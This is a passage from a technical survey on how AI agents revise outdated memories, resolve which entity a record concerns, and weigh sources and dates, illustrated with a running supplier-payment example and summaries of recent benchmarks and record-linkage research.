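In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a test of the two unstated kinds of conflict. They define an implicit conflict as one where a new remark, combined with general knowledge, implies that an earlier belief is false, but no later remark explicitly negates or corrects it. In one example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The injury changes the user's health, but it also makes the old belief about commuting unsafe to act on.

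The test has 400 scenarios about everyday life. Language models wrote the old and new remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Chao and colleagues placed each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, among unrelated conversations. Each scenario has three questions, making 1,200 in total. For the cyclist they are:

- a direct question, which asks whether the user still cycles to work;
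- a false premise, which asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- a practical request, in which the user wants a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the injury.

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the percentage correct, first for conflicts about the same attribute and then for propagated conflicts. All the memory systems, including Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

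| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models given the chat history** | | | | |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
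| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
| **Memory systems** | | | | |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
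| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |

False premises matter most for agents because instructions often contain assumptions. "Pay the July invoice into Northgate's usual account" assumes that this account hasn't changed. Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92% of outdated beliefs about the same attribute when asked directly, but rejected only 30% of requests that took them for granted. Propagated conflicts, where a change to one attribute makes a belief about another outdated, were harder for nearly every system.

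Apart from CUPMem, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. Zep can end an old fact only after it detects a contradiction. LightMem often retrieved the new remark but didn't use it. The new remark was among the 20 items retrieved for 77.5% of the direct questions and false premises, but even then LightMem failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false premises. The trouble began when LightMem stored the new remark. The old one was among the three most closely related memories 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

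CUPMem makes that judgement when new information arrives:

1. It extracts possible changes to the user's situation from the new conversation.
2. It collects old memories about the same attributes, about other attributes that the change might affect, and about similar subjects. A change of address, for example, leads it to check memories about commuting.
3. A language model marks each old memory to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown.
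4. When answering, CUPMem uses only active memories as current facts and blocks premises that rely on retired ones.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It was still much worse than Gemini-3.1-pro at practical requests, which require the system to apply the new information as well as reject the old.

The scores are also a poor measure of excessive withdrawal. The old belief has become false in every scenario, so a system that retired beliefs too readily would lose no points on the direct questions. Some of the conflicts are debatable too. In one scenario, a user who has grown used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. STALE treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday would explain the scorpion equally well, so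 a cautious agent would ask whether the user had moved.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report later scores in *TRACE*. They turned the propagated conflicts into episodes in which an agent leaves a team, four others change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old memory. Their software, also called TRACE, scans for later events that might affect a memory, then uses a model to check whether each event invalidates it.

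| Model | Best of five other methods | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

These episodes differ too much from the original test for a direct comparison, but an explicit check helped all three models. On a smaller set with the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE scored 58.9%. CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE. Using that many tokens would be hard to justify for a restaurant preference, but less so for a large payment.

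### Following dependencies with PACMI

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, combine a language model's judgement with the older idea of stored justifications. PACMI keeps memories in a graph with two types of link. A "supports" link runs from a fact to a claim based on it, and a "used by" link runs from a claim to a decision that relied on it. Each memory has one of four states, which raises or lowers its ranking when the agent searches for current information:

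| State | Meaning | Change to search score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | It can support current decisions | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | It depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | It is mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

When Northgate's notice arrives, PACMI would proceed as follows:

1. It adds the notice to the graph and selects up to six memories that the notice might affect.
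2. A language model classifies the notice's relation to each memory: duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible at a different time, or unrelated. Fixed rules then constrain these judgements.
3. The bank letter's entry for account 41 becomes superseded, because the notice updates it. PACMI leaves memories that depend on other memories to the next step.
4. It follows the links outwards from the letter. The claim that this invoice's supplier uses account 41 becomes "needs verification", and the decision to pay into that account becomes "historical only". If several routes reach a memory, PACMI applies the state lowest in the table. Northgate's delivery address stays active because no link connects it to the letter.
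5. When a question or instruction comes in, PACMI ranks memories by relevance, date and state, and gives the model the top five with their states. For questions about the past, it favours superseded and historical memories instead.
6. A language model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If somebody writes "pay the July invoice into account 41", PACMI adds both the old and the current account to the prompt.

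Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with six memories each. Each case had one question about the current state, one with an outdated premise and one about the past. PACMI got 3 of the 300 answers wrong, compared with 29 for the best of five other methods. The whole difference came from the questions with outdated premises. A method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had destroyed the old values.

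Most of PACMI's advantage came from the premise check. Without it, errors on the 100 outdated premises rose from 3 to 50. Without propagation along the links, errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, so the new evidence reached the model 98.7% of the time, and the model could often infer the consequences without propagation. Propagation may matter more in a store with thousands of memories, but nobody has tested PACMI on one.

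The starting graph was also correct and complete, because annotators had supplied the links. In every case, one fact supported a claim that a decision used, and three other memories were unaffected. PACMI found every affected memory, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this only confirms that the software follows links correctly. A real agent would have to create the links as it worked, even for steps done by a language model, which software can't trace, and a missing link would leave the dependent claim active.

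PACMI's links also don't distinguish facts that a claim needs together from facts that would each be enough, a weakness that the test could not reveal. Suppose new evidence shows that the register entry p was wrong. PACMI would mark the claim about account 41 as needing verification and a planned payment as historical, although q and m together still support both. De Kleer's labels avoid this because {q, m} remains. PACMI could store such labels and change a memory's state only when no environment remained.

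### Withdrawing too little or too much

Withdrawing too little can be worse than having no memory. *TEPA* (2026) describes a memory that revokes outdated entries. When the correct answers were completely reversed partway through a test, an agent that could not revoke entries did worse than one with no memory. When one fact simply replaced another, revocation raised the score from 0.63 to 0.89. A rule that always kept the latest value also scored 0.89, so explicit updates may not need anything more elaborate. Xiong and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from TRACE when new information clearly replaced the old.

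Withdrawing too much is easier to overlook than withdrawing too little. In another test, Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with a policy that discarded a returning agent's entire memory. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected over 98% of the outdated information. Yet agents with no old memory answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly, and did better than TRACE with two of the three models. They could still read the team's current plans, which probably made up for most of the loss. An agent could not recover a manager's spoken approval this way if the only record of it was in the discarded memory.

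Better judgement can reduce both missed replacements and wrongly archived facts. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAM, a memory for patient records. A newly prescribed drug may replace an earlier one or be taken alongside it, so keeping only the latest entry could hide a drug that the patient still takes. STAM moves replaced facts to a history, with the reason and a link to the newer fact. On one set of synthetic patient records, it caught 53.9% of replacements, compared with 28.6% for fixed rules, and wrongly archived fewer current facts.

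On the same records, with GPT-5 answering, CUPMem scored 20.4%, the lowest of eight memory systems, while STAM scored 52.9%. Haghifam and colleagues had an interest in STAM doing well, but CUPMem's predefined categories also suit everyday life better than medicine. CUPMem's success on STALE may therefore not carry over to invoices and supplier records without new categories.

An agent can also leave a conflict open and decline to answer. *StateFuse* (2026) compared this approach with choosing the latest value. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, choosing the latest value gave 97.5% correct answers, while abstaining when the conflict was unresolved gave 64.9%. Abstaining did worse because the latest value was almost always right in that test. The latest value would be wrong if it came from a forged notice of new bank details.

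The better policy depends on the cost of each error. If a $1,000 payment to the wrong account would be lost and a call to Northgate costs $5, the call is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing that error. The agent should therefore stop the payment when the fact is in doubt, long before there is enough evidence to declare it false. Marking the fact with a state such as "needs verification" allows this.

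### Actions that have already taken effect

Withdrawing the belief about account 41 doesn't bring back the money the company sent on 10 June. The company must also withdraw its conclusion that the invoice is settled, because that assumed the money had reached Northgate. But it should keep the fact that it paid into account 41 on 10 June, which rests on the bank's record of the transfer and is still true. If the agent marked the payment as outdated too, it could lose the information needed to recover the money.

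Once Northgate has confirmed the notice, the company has several things to do:

1. Stop any payment to account 41 that has not yet gone through. A ledger of open decisions would help to find these.
2. Look for other completed payments to account 41 since 1 June.
3. Ask the bank to recall the money, and ask Northgate whether it can still reach funds in the old account.
4. Mark the invoice as under investigation. If it simply returns to "unpaid", the agent may send the money to account 88 while Northgate is recovering the first payment, and so pay twice.
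5. Correct anything the agent told others on the strength of the payment, such as a message to Northgate that the invoice was settled.

PACMI would mark the old decision "historical only", which preserves it but does not start any of this work. If the payment was one step in a longer task, the company can redo only the steps that used account 41. Each correction also has its own facts to check. For example, the agent would make a second mistake if it asked the bank to recall $1,000 when the payment was $600.

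## Which person or thing a fact is about

The case for account 41 depends on the invoice, the register entry and the bank letter all being about the same company. Suppose a second company, also called Northgate, rents an office in the supplier's building and sent the invoice. An agent that checked only the sources and dates of the register entry and the letter would find the same evidence for account 41, and would pay the supplier for the other Northgate's work.

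Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records or mentions refer to the same person or thing. Errors include treating two things as one, as in this example, which is called a false merge, and treating one thing as two, which is called a false split. A false split can make a stale fact look current. If the company kept Northgate's records in two unconnected groups, a clerk might file the notice of a new account in one group while the agent read the old account number from the other. The agent would then send Northgate's payment to the old account.

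Tax numbers and other unique identifiers would show which person or thing a record is about in most cases, if every record had one and nobody mistyped it. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes how Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked Canadian marriage and birth records without them in 1959, by combining names, initials, ages and birthplaces, none of which was reliable alone. Their program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

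### Weighing the evidence for a match

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), turned this approach into a general theory. Software compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field:

- the m-probability, the chance that the field agrees if the records concern the same entity;
- the u-probability, the chance that it agrees if they concern different entities.

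*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the widely used matching program Splink, describes the m-probability (unrelated to the fact m in the Northgate example) as a measure of data quality and the u-probability as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and changes of address lower the m-probability. The u-probability is about 0.5 for a person's sex but only about 0.0001 for a date of birth.

Each comparison then contributes a weight. Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives the formulas in their usual form:

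- agreement: log₂(m/u)
- disagreement: log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

A weight of 1 doubles the odds that the records match, and a weight of −1 halves them. For the invoice and the supplier's register entry, with invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.57 |
| Postcode | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.17 |
| Tax number | Disagrees | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −5.64 |
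| Total | | | | 5.10 |

If the company's software merges records at a total of 5, it will merge the two Northgates even though their tax numbers differ, which most people would take as nearly decisive evidence against a match. An m-probability of 0.98 means that the tax number disagrees in 2% of true matches, so a disagreement divides the odds of a match by only about 50, while the name and postcode multiply them by 1,710. If the tax number disagreed in only 1 in 1,000 true matches, its weight would be −9.97 and the total 0.77, well below the threshold. The decision to merge therefore depends on an error rate that the company may only have guessed.

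To get the probability of a match, Splink adds to this total a weight for how likely a match was before anyone compared the records. If the invoice was equally likely to come from any of the company's 500 suppliers, the odds for this one start at 1 to 499, a weight of −8.96. That brings the total to −3.87, or a probability of about 6%. For the company to be 95% sure of a match, the fields would have to contribute about 13.2. Agreement on the tax number alone would contribute 13.3.

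Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves those in between for a person to review. The user first chooses the highest acceptable rates of false links and missed links. Fellegi and Sunter proved that ranking pairs by the ratio of their two probabilities leaves the fewest for review at those rates. With thresholds of 0 and 13, for example, the two Northgates would go to a person, who could look up both tax numbers.

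The theory also allows different weights for different values of a field. Agreement on a rare name should count for more than agreement on a common one. If 5% of unrelated pairs shared the name Northgate instead of 1%, its weight would drop from 6.57 to 4.25. Some programs give partial credit for near-agreement, which suits misspelt names but is riskier for tax numbers, because two companies' numbers may differ by a single digit.

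Matching methods can't help if the software never compares the right records. Two files of 100,000 records each contain 10 billion possible pairs, so most systems compare only records in the same block, such as those with similar-sounding names, and treat every other pair as a non-match. An agent's search also limits which records it considers. If it searches for "Northgate" and the register lists the supplier under its former name, the agent may choose the best of several wrong candidates.

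### Evidence that is not independent

Adding the weights assumes that each field provides separate evidence, so that two different companies with the same name are no more likely to share a postcode than two with different names. This is often untrue, because companies in the same group may share a name and an office. Suppose half of the pairs of different companies with the same name also share a postcode. When the names match, the postcode's u-probability is then 0.5 instead of 0.05, and its weight drops from 4.17 to 0.85. This lowers the total for the two Northgates from 5.1 to 1.8. Treating related fields as separate evidence therefore creates false corroboration, just as it does with related documents.

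Fellegi and Sunter recognised this problem but believed that matching would be "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files held enough identifying information. Daggy, Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on a county health department's 779,466 patient records in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* (2013). They compared 618,213 pairs with the same first and last names and found that pairs that agreed on telephone number also tended to agree on ZIP code. With a model that assumed independence, they classified 1,152 pairs as matches, compared with 1,082 when the model allowed for this dependence. They thought the larger number probably included false matches, but they did not check which matches were correct.

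Missing information can also violate the assumption. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes English infection records in which patients without a National Health Service (NHS) number were also more likely to lack a surname, so one badly completed form could count against a match twice. According to Binette and Steorts, staff on the 1990 US census chose thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs, partly because the theoretical error rates did not hold in practice. A company has the same reason to test its thresholds on pairs of its own records that it already knows do or do not match.

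### Matching errors and the people they affect

Such tests commonly measure sensitivity, the share of true matches that the software finds, and positive predictive value, the share of its declared matches that are correct. The rate of false matches among non-matching pairs can be misleading by itself. If the company compared each invoice with 500 suppliers, a rate of only 0.2% would still produce about one false match per invoice.

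Health researchers have measured matching errors in detail because they rely on linked records to follow patients over time. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested the rule used to link patients' hospital records across England. The rule required the same sex and date of birth, plus one of the following:

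1. the same NHS number;
2. the same hospital patient number and postcode;
3. the same postcode, unless the NHS numbers differed or the postcode was a communal one.

The rule was applied to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units. A specialist registry had already identified the patients by weighing more fields and reviewing doubtful pairs by hand. Compared with the registry, the rule missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%) and made 176 false matches among 77,810 non-matches (0.2%). When two admissions of one child are not linked, they look like single admissions of two children, so the rule underestimated the readmission rate by 3.8%.

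The errors also fell unevenly. After adjusting for age, sex and other factors, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found these odds of at least one error, relative to White patients:

| Ethnic group | False match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Black | 4.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Other | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |

Few patients had a false match, so those ratios are imprecise. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 9.4. The registry's own matching may also contain mistakes. The rule can merge same-sex twins who live together if one twin's NHS number is missing, because the twins share every field in the rule's third option. The matching software merged two companies in one building in much the same way.

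Linkage errors can distort research even when the overall rate is low, if they affect some groups more than others. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* examined links between babies' records and their mothers'. There were 71,884 correct links, 636 links to the wrong mother and 297 babies without a link. Babies with a medical condition made up 8.7% of the correct links but 30.3% of the missed ones, so a study of the linked records would undercount them. False matches have less predictable effects. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains that they can weaken a real association or create one that doesn't exist.

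More sophisticated matching doesn't remove the differences. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Fellegi and Sunter's method on four sets of Indiana records, using 62,000 pairs reviewed by hand. Sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across the databases and age groups. The lowest figure for any racial group is unclear, because the abstract gives 0.85 and the results section gives 0.58. Accuracy varied with the quality of each database, so a good result on one set of records is weak evidence of how the same software will perform on another.

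These errors can also harm the people they concern. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, sold a product that checked people's first and last names, but not their dates of birth, against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the product had matched his name to the list. His lawsuit, TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez, reached the US Supreme Court in 2021. It covered 8,185 people, and TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses.

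Requiring exact matches causes the opposite harm. Georgia required voter registrations to match driver or Social Security records exactly, so a typing error or an alternative spelling could put a registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research showing that the law could mainly affect non-white voters. They also attribute about 670,000 cancelled registrations in 2017 to the law, but that figure appears to be the state's total for all reasons that year.

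### How one wrong match spreads

Matching systems often use transitivity to save work. If record A matches B, and B matches C, the system treats A and C as a match without comparing them. A wrong answer can then affect pairs the system never compared. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculated this effect when a language model makes the comparisons and the system never revisits an accepted answer.

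Suppose the company has eight records of Northgate, which form 28 pairs. Seven correct answers of "same" are enough to connect them all. If one of the seven is wrongly "different", the records split into two groups, and the system treats every pair between the groups as different. Groups of k and 8 − k records produce k(8 − k) wrong pairs, so a split of 1 and 7 produces 7 and a split of 4 and 4 produces 16.

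The order of the comparisons determines which split occurs. If the system compares one chosen record with each of the others, a single error detaches only one record. If it links the records in a chain, an error in the middle splits them in half. When each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong pairs is about:

- 0.28 if the system asks about all 28 pairs and uses each answer as it stands;
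- 0.49 if it compares one record with the other seven;
- 0.84 if it links the records in a chain.

In Gui and Shen's simulations with 100 records and a 10% error rate, 17.4% of pairs were wrongly separated when every other record was compared with the same one, and 45.8% when the comparisons were made in a random order.

Gui and Shen ran a test with real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024, which judged whether citations referred to the same paper. It was wrong on 6.6% of pairs that should have matched. Comparing the most similar citations first produced 0.85 wrong pairs per wrong answer, while comparing everything with one record produced 1.23. The model rarely erred on very similar citations, so the comparisons that held the groups together were mostly right. When Gui and Shen spread the same number of errors randomly, the similar-first method rose to 3.48 wrong pairs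 per wrong answer and the single-record method to 1.73.

That part of the test contained only records that belonged together, so it could not produce a false merge. Starting with the most similar pairs may be a poor policy where different companies look alike, because the two Northgates would be among the first records compared. If one wrong "same" joins a complete group of five records to a complete group of four, it creates 20 wrong pairs. Gui and Shen prove that the expected damage from a false merge depends only on the two entities involved. A larger supplier register therefore doesn't make each false merge worse, though it creates more opportunities for them.

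*Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (Wang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a softer form of transitivity. It gives each record a probability of belonging to each group, based on the record's neighbours and how similar they are, and uses a language model only for difficult cases. A payment agent could apply the same caution to long chains. If an invoice matches the supplier's register entry only through four links, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 81%. Comparing the invoice directly with the register entry would improve on that with little effort.

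### Agents that act on the wrong thing

Before an agent can act on a request, it has to connect words such as "Northgate" or "tomorrow's meeting" to a particular record. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies cases where an agent chooses the right tool but the wrong target. For example, an agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" emails the wrong Alex.

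In one study, five models each tried 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They tried every task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. No run used the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required the agent to act, 24% to 26% of runs acted on the wrong entity. A test that checked only the choice of tool would have passed all of these runs.

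The figure does not estimate how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. Babu and Indukuri designed most tasks to be ambiguous, and in some the request did not identify a single target at all. The right response was to ask, but these four methods did not allow it. From the published percentages, one can work out that the most direct method acted on the wrong entity in 78 of 300 runs:

| Type of task | Runs | Wrong entity |
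|---|---|---|
| The right target depends on a date or a particular event | 40 | 40 |
| No unique target | 25 | 25 |
| Shared names, or one name across several systems | 65 | 13 |
| All other tasks | 170 | 0 |

About a third of the failures were therefore unavoidable under the test's rules. Half came from time-dependent tasks, typically because the agent rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. None came from tasks with similar customer accounts, the tasks most like the case of the two Northgates. That is mildly reassuring, but the test was small and its accounts may have been easy to tell apart.

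Two other methods let the agent defer when the target was uncertain. Neither acted on the wrong entity, but they completed only 32% and 26% of tasks, compared with 74% to 75% for the methods that had to act. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted only questions about tasks they had labelled unambiguous. In about 60% of all runs, the more successful of the two methods deferred even though a correct target existed. Requiring an identity check before acting is useful, but a check this strict would send most of a company's payments back to its staff.

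An agent can also match the right entity at the start of a task and switch to a wrong one later. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), the same researchers tested eight models on 200 multi-step tasks, and this happened in 18% of the tasks where it could. When they deliberately introduced errors, locking in the first choice for the whole task raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746, because every later step repeated the mistake. Having a model reread the original instruction and check the target reduced wrong actions by 79%. An agent should therefore carry forward the reason for a match as well as the identifier, so that a later step can check the match.

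An agent may also act on the right entity and then describe it with facts about another. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, looked for this in four open models working on shopping, airline, telecom and retail tasks. Their definition covers three kinds of unsupported claim about the entity the agent chose:

- the claim is true of another entity that the agent looked at;
- the claim repeats something the user asked for as if it were a known feature of the chosen entity;
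- the claim contradicts the chosen entity's record and has neither of those origins.

Only the first kind of error attaches one entity's facts to another. The share of task attempts with any of the three kinds ranged from 0.4% for Gemma on retail tasks to 54.1% for Qwen on telecom tasks. All the telecom errors by Qwen and Llama were facts about another entity, while all of Mixtral's contradicted the chosen entity's record. On shopping tasks, most errors repeated the user's requirements. Zhu and colleagues selected the shopping sample to contain more errors, so its high rates don't show how common errors are.

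An agent can make such an error and still complete its task correctly. Of the telecom tasks that Qwen completed correctly, 17.1% contained one, but that is only about seven cases, because Qwen completed only about 41 of 1,000 telecom tasks correctly. In the Northgate example, an agent might pay the right company and then report the other Northgate's payment terms. If the software saves that report as a memory, the error can affect the next payment.

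Zhu and colleagues also built a method that estimates, from a model's internal state, which claims are likely to be wrong. It then replaces a doubtful value with one from the chosen entity's record or deletes the claim. On shopping tasks, it reduced the share of affected attempts from 51.4% to 6.2% and left 80.7% of the original number of claims. They measured the improvement with the same detection procedure, plus manual spot checks, so the true gain may be smaller. For values already in a database, software could avoid the problem by using the entity's identifier to copy them into the report.

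### Storing a match so that it can be undone

Matching systems often finish by combining the matched records into one representative record. This is convenient but destroys information. If the software merges the two Northgates and keeps one address, one tax number and one account, nobody can later tell from that record which company each value described. It would be safer to keep every original record unchanged and store the match as a separate fact. Fact m might look like this:

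| Part of the stored match | Example |
|---|---|
| Records compared | The invoice and Northgate's entry in the supplier register |
| Verdict | Same company |
| Evidence | The names and tax numbers agree; the invoice has no postcode |
| Decided by | Matching software, with its version and settings |
| Valid time | No end date |
| Transaction time | From 5 June |

Software can still show an employee a single page for Northgate, built from the originals and the current matches. The evidence shows a reviewer whether the match relied on a tax number or only on a name. The version and settings help the company find similar mistakes. For example, if it discovers that a threshold of 5 was too low, it can search for every match the software accepted at that threshold.

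Each match needs to be recorded separately. The example has used a single token, m, for two matches, one between the invoice and the register entry and one between the invoice and the bank letter. With separate tokens, m₁ and m₂, the support for account 41 becomes pm₁ + qm₂. An error in matching the letter would then remove only qm₂.

The company should also store verdicts of "different", with their evidence. Otherwise the software may compare the two Northgates again next month and repeat the merge an employee has just undone. A verdict of "undecided" is useful too. *Agentic ER* (Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that keep provisional groups of records and update their beliefs about each match as they search other sources or ask a person. It sets out a research direction and does not test a working system.

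A match can also become true on a particular date. If Northgate merges with another company on 1 July, records of the two may refer to the same legal entity only from that day, so the match's valid time should start then. If a match was a mistake, the company keeping the records should end only the match's transaction time, as it would for a typing error.

Once the company has withdrawn a mistaken match, it can trace and withdraw the conclusions that relied on it. Information that arrived while the records were merged is harder to sort out. Suppose an employee told the agent then that "Northgate now wants payment within 14 days", and the agent added this to the merged record. After the records are separated, the note could be about either company called Northgate. If the agent also saved the original message and the invoice under discussion, the company can assign the note to the right one.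 Otherwise, somebody has to ask the employee.

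## Whether language models heed sources and dates

A company can store each fact with its source, its dates and the evidence for whom it concerns. The simplest way to use these labels is to put them in the model's context beside the fact and rely on the model to take them into account. Suppose the agent is preparing Northgate's July payment, and its context contains three account numbers:

| Account | Source | Recorded |
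|---|---|---|
| 41 | Signed letter from the bank | 2 March |
| 88 | Notice of change, confirmed by phone with Northgate | 12 June |
| 63 | Email from an unknown address | 20 June |

The right account is 88. To choose it reliably, the model needs three abilities:

- noticing: telling which source and date belong to which number;
- weighing: letting the sources and dates decide between the numbers;
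- isolation: keeping evidence that has no authority, here the email, from affecting the payment, even if the notice is missing from the context.

The email is also the newest of the three, so a model that relied only on dates and took the latest number would send the money to a stranger.

### Noticing a better source without following it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether 13 models notice evidence of a source's reliability and whether they give it weight when choosing an answer. In one test, two sources disagreed about a question with two possible answers. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it would choose. They then swapped the records, changing nothing else, and measured how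 far the model's choices shifted.

They set no correct answer for these choices. But a source that is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, so a model should always side with the other one, which would be a shift of 100 points. Similar tests varied whether the reports came from separate observations, when the events happened, and the order of the reports in the text. The table gives the size of each shift in percentage points for seven of the models:

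| Model | Identified the better source | Source's record | Separate observations | Time of event | Order in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |
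| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 8.2 |

All seven models could tell which source was better, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not shift at all. Qwen3.5-27B responded almost as strongly to the irrelevant order of the text as to the time of the event. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Sol would give a company an agent that relied much more on a source's record. The new agent might also rely less on whether the evidence was independent, but GPT-6 Sol shifted by 42.3 points in a different test of independence, so its weighting depends on the situation.

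Repeating a claim can also reverse a language model's preference for the more credible source. Schuster and colleagues found this in 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), according to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use what they had detected. Restating the facts about each source raised the shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no clear difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the shift by a further 39 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47 in Qwen3.6-27B, to about 65 in both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points. For Northgate, these results suggest adding the rule "a confirmed notice replaces an earlier bank letter" to the prompt, as well as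 labelling the notice and the letter.

### An audit of authority

A source's authority depends on what it is used for. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) therefore defines authority separately for each later use of a statement, and distinguishes it from truth, confidence and general usefulness. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, apply this idea to each part of an action. If a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice, an old address in memory is irrelevant to the choice of the email tool, but the agent could use it instead of the right address in the recipient field.

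Their audit has 450 tasks, each asking for one next action. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted the rest from two existing tests of agents. Every task has eight pieces of evidence, such as the user's request, a lookup result, a stale memory or an untrusted note. The researchers labelled each piece three times, once for the tool and once for each of two arguments:

- valid, if its source may settle that part of the action and it supports the right choice;
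- invalid, if its source may not settle that part and it supports a different choice;
- neutral, in most other cases.

For the main experiment, they removed the invalid evidence from each task and added one statement, which either supported the right choice or competed with it. They labelled the statement trusted and current in one version and untrusted and external in the other, and changed nothing else. The score in the table is the sum of the log-odds of each token in the right choice. For a choice of one token, a fall of 2.08 divides the odds by about 8, and a fall of 1.10 divides them by about 3.

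| Added statement | Label | Change in score | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.7% |
| Supports the right choice | Trusted | +0.45 | 5.7% |
| Supports the right choice | Untrusted | −0.05 | 6.0% |
| Competes with it | Trusted | −2.08 | 12.2% |
| Competes with it | Untrusted | −1.10 | 9.5% |

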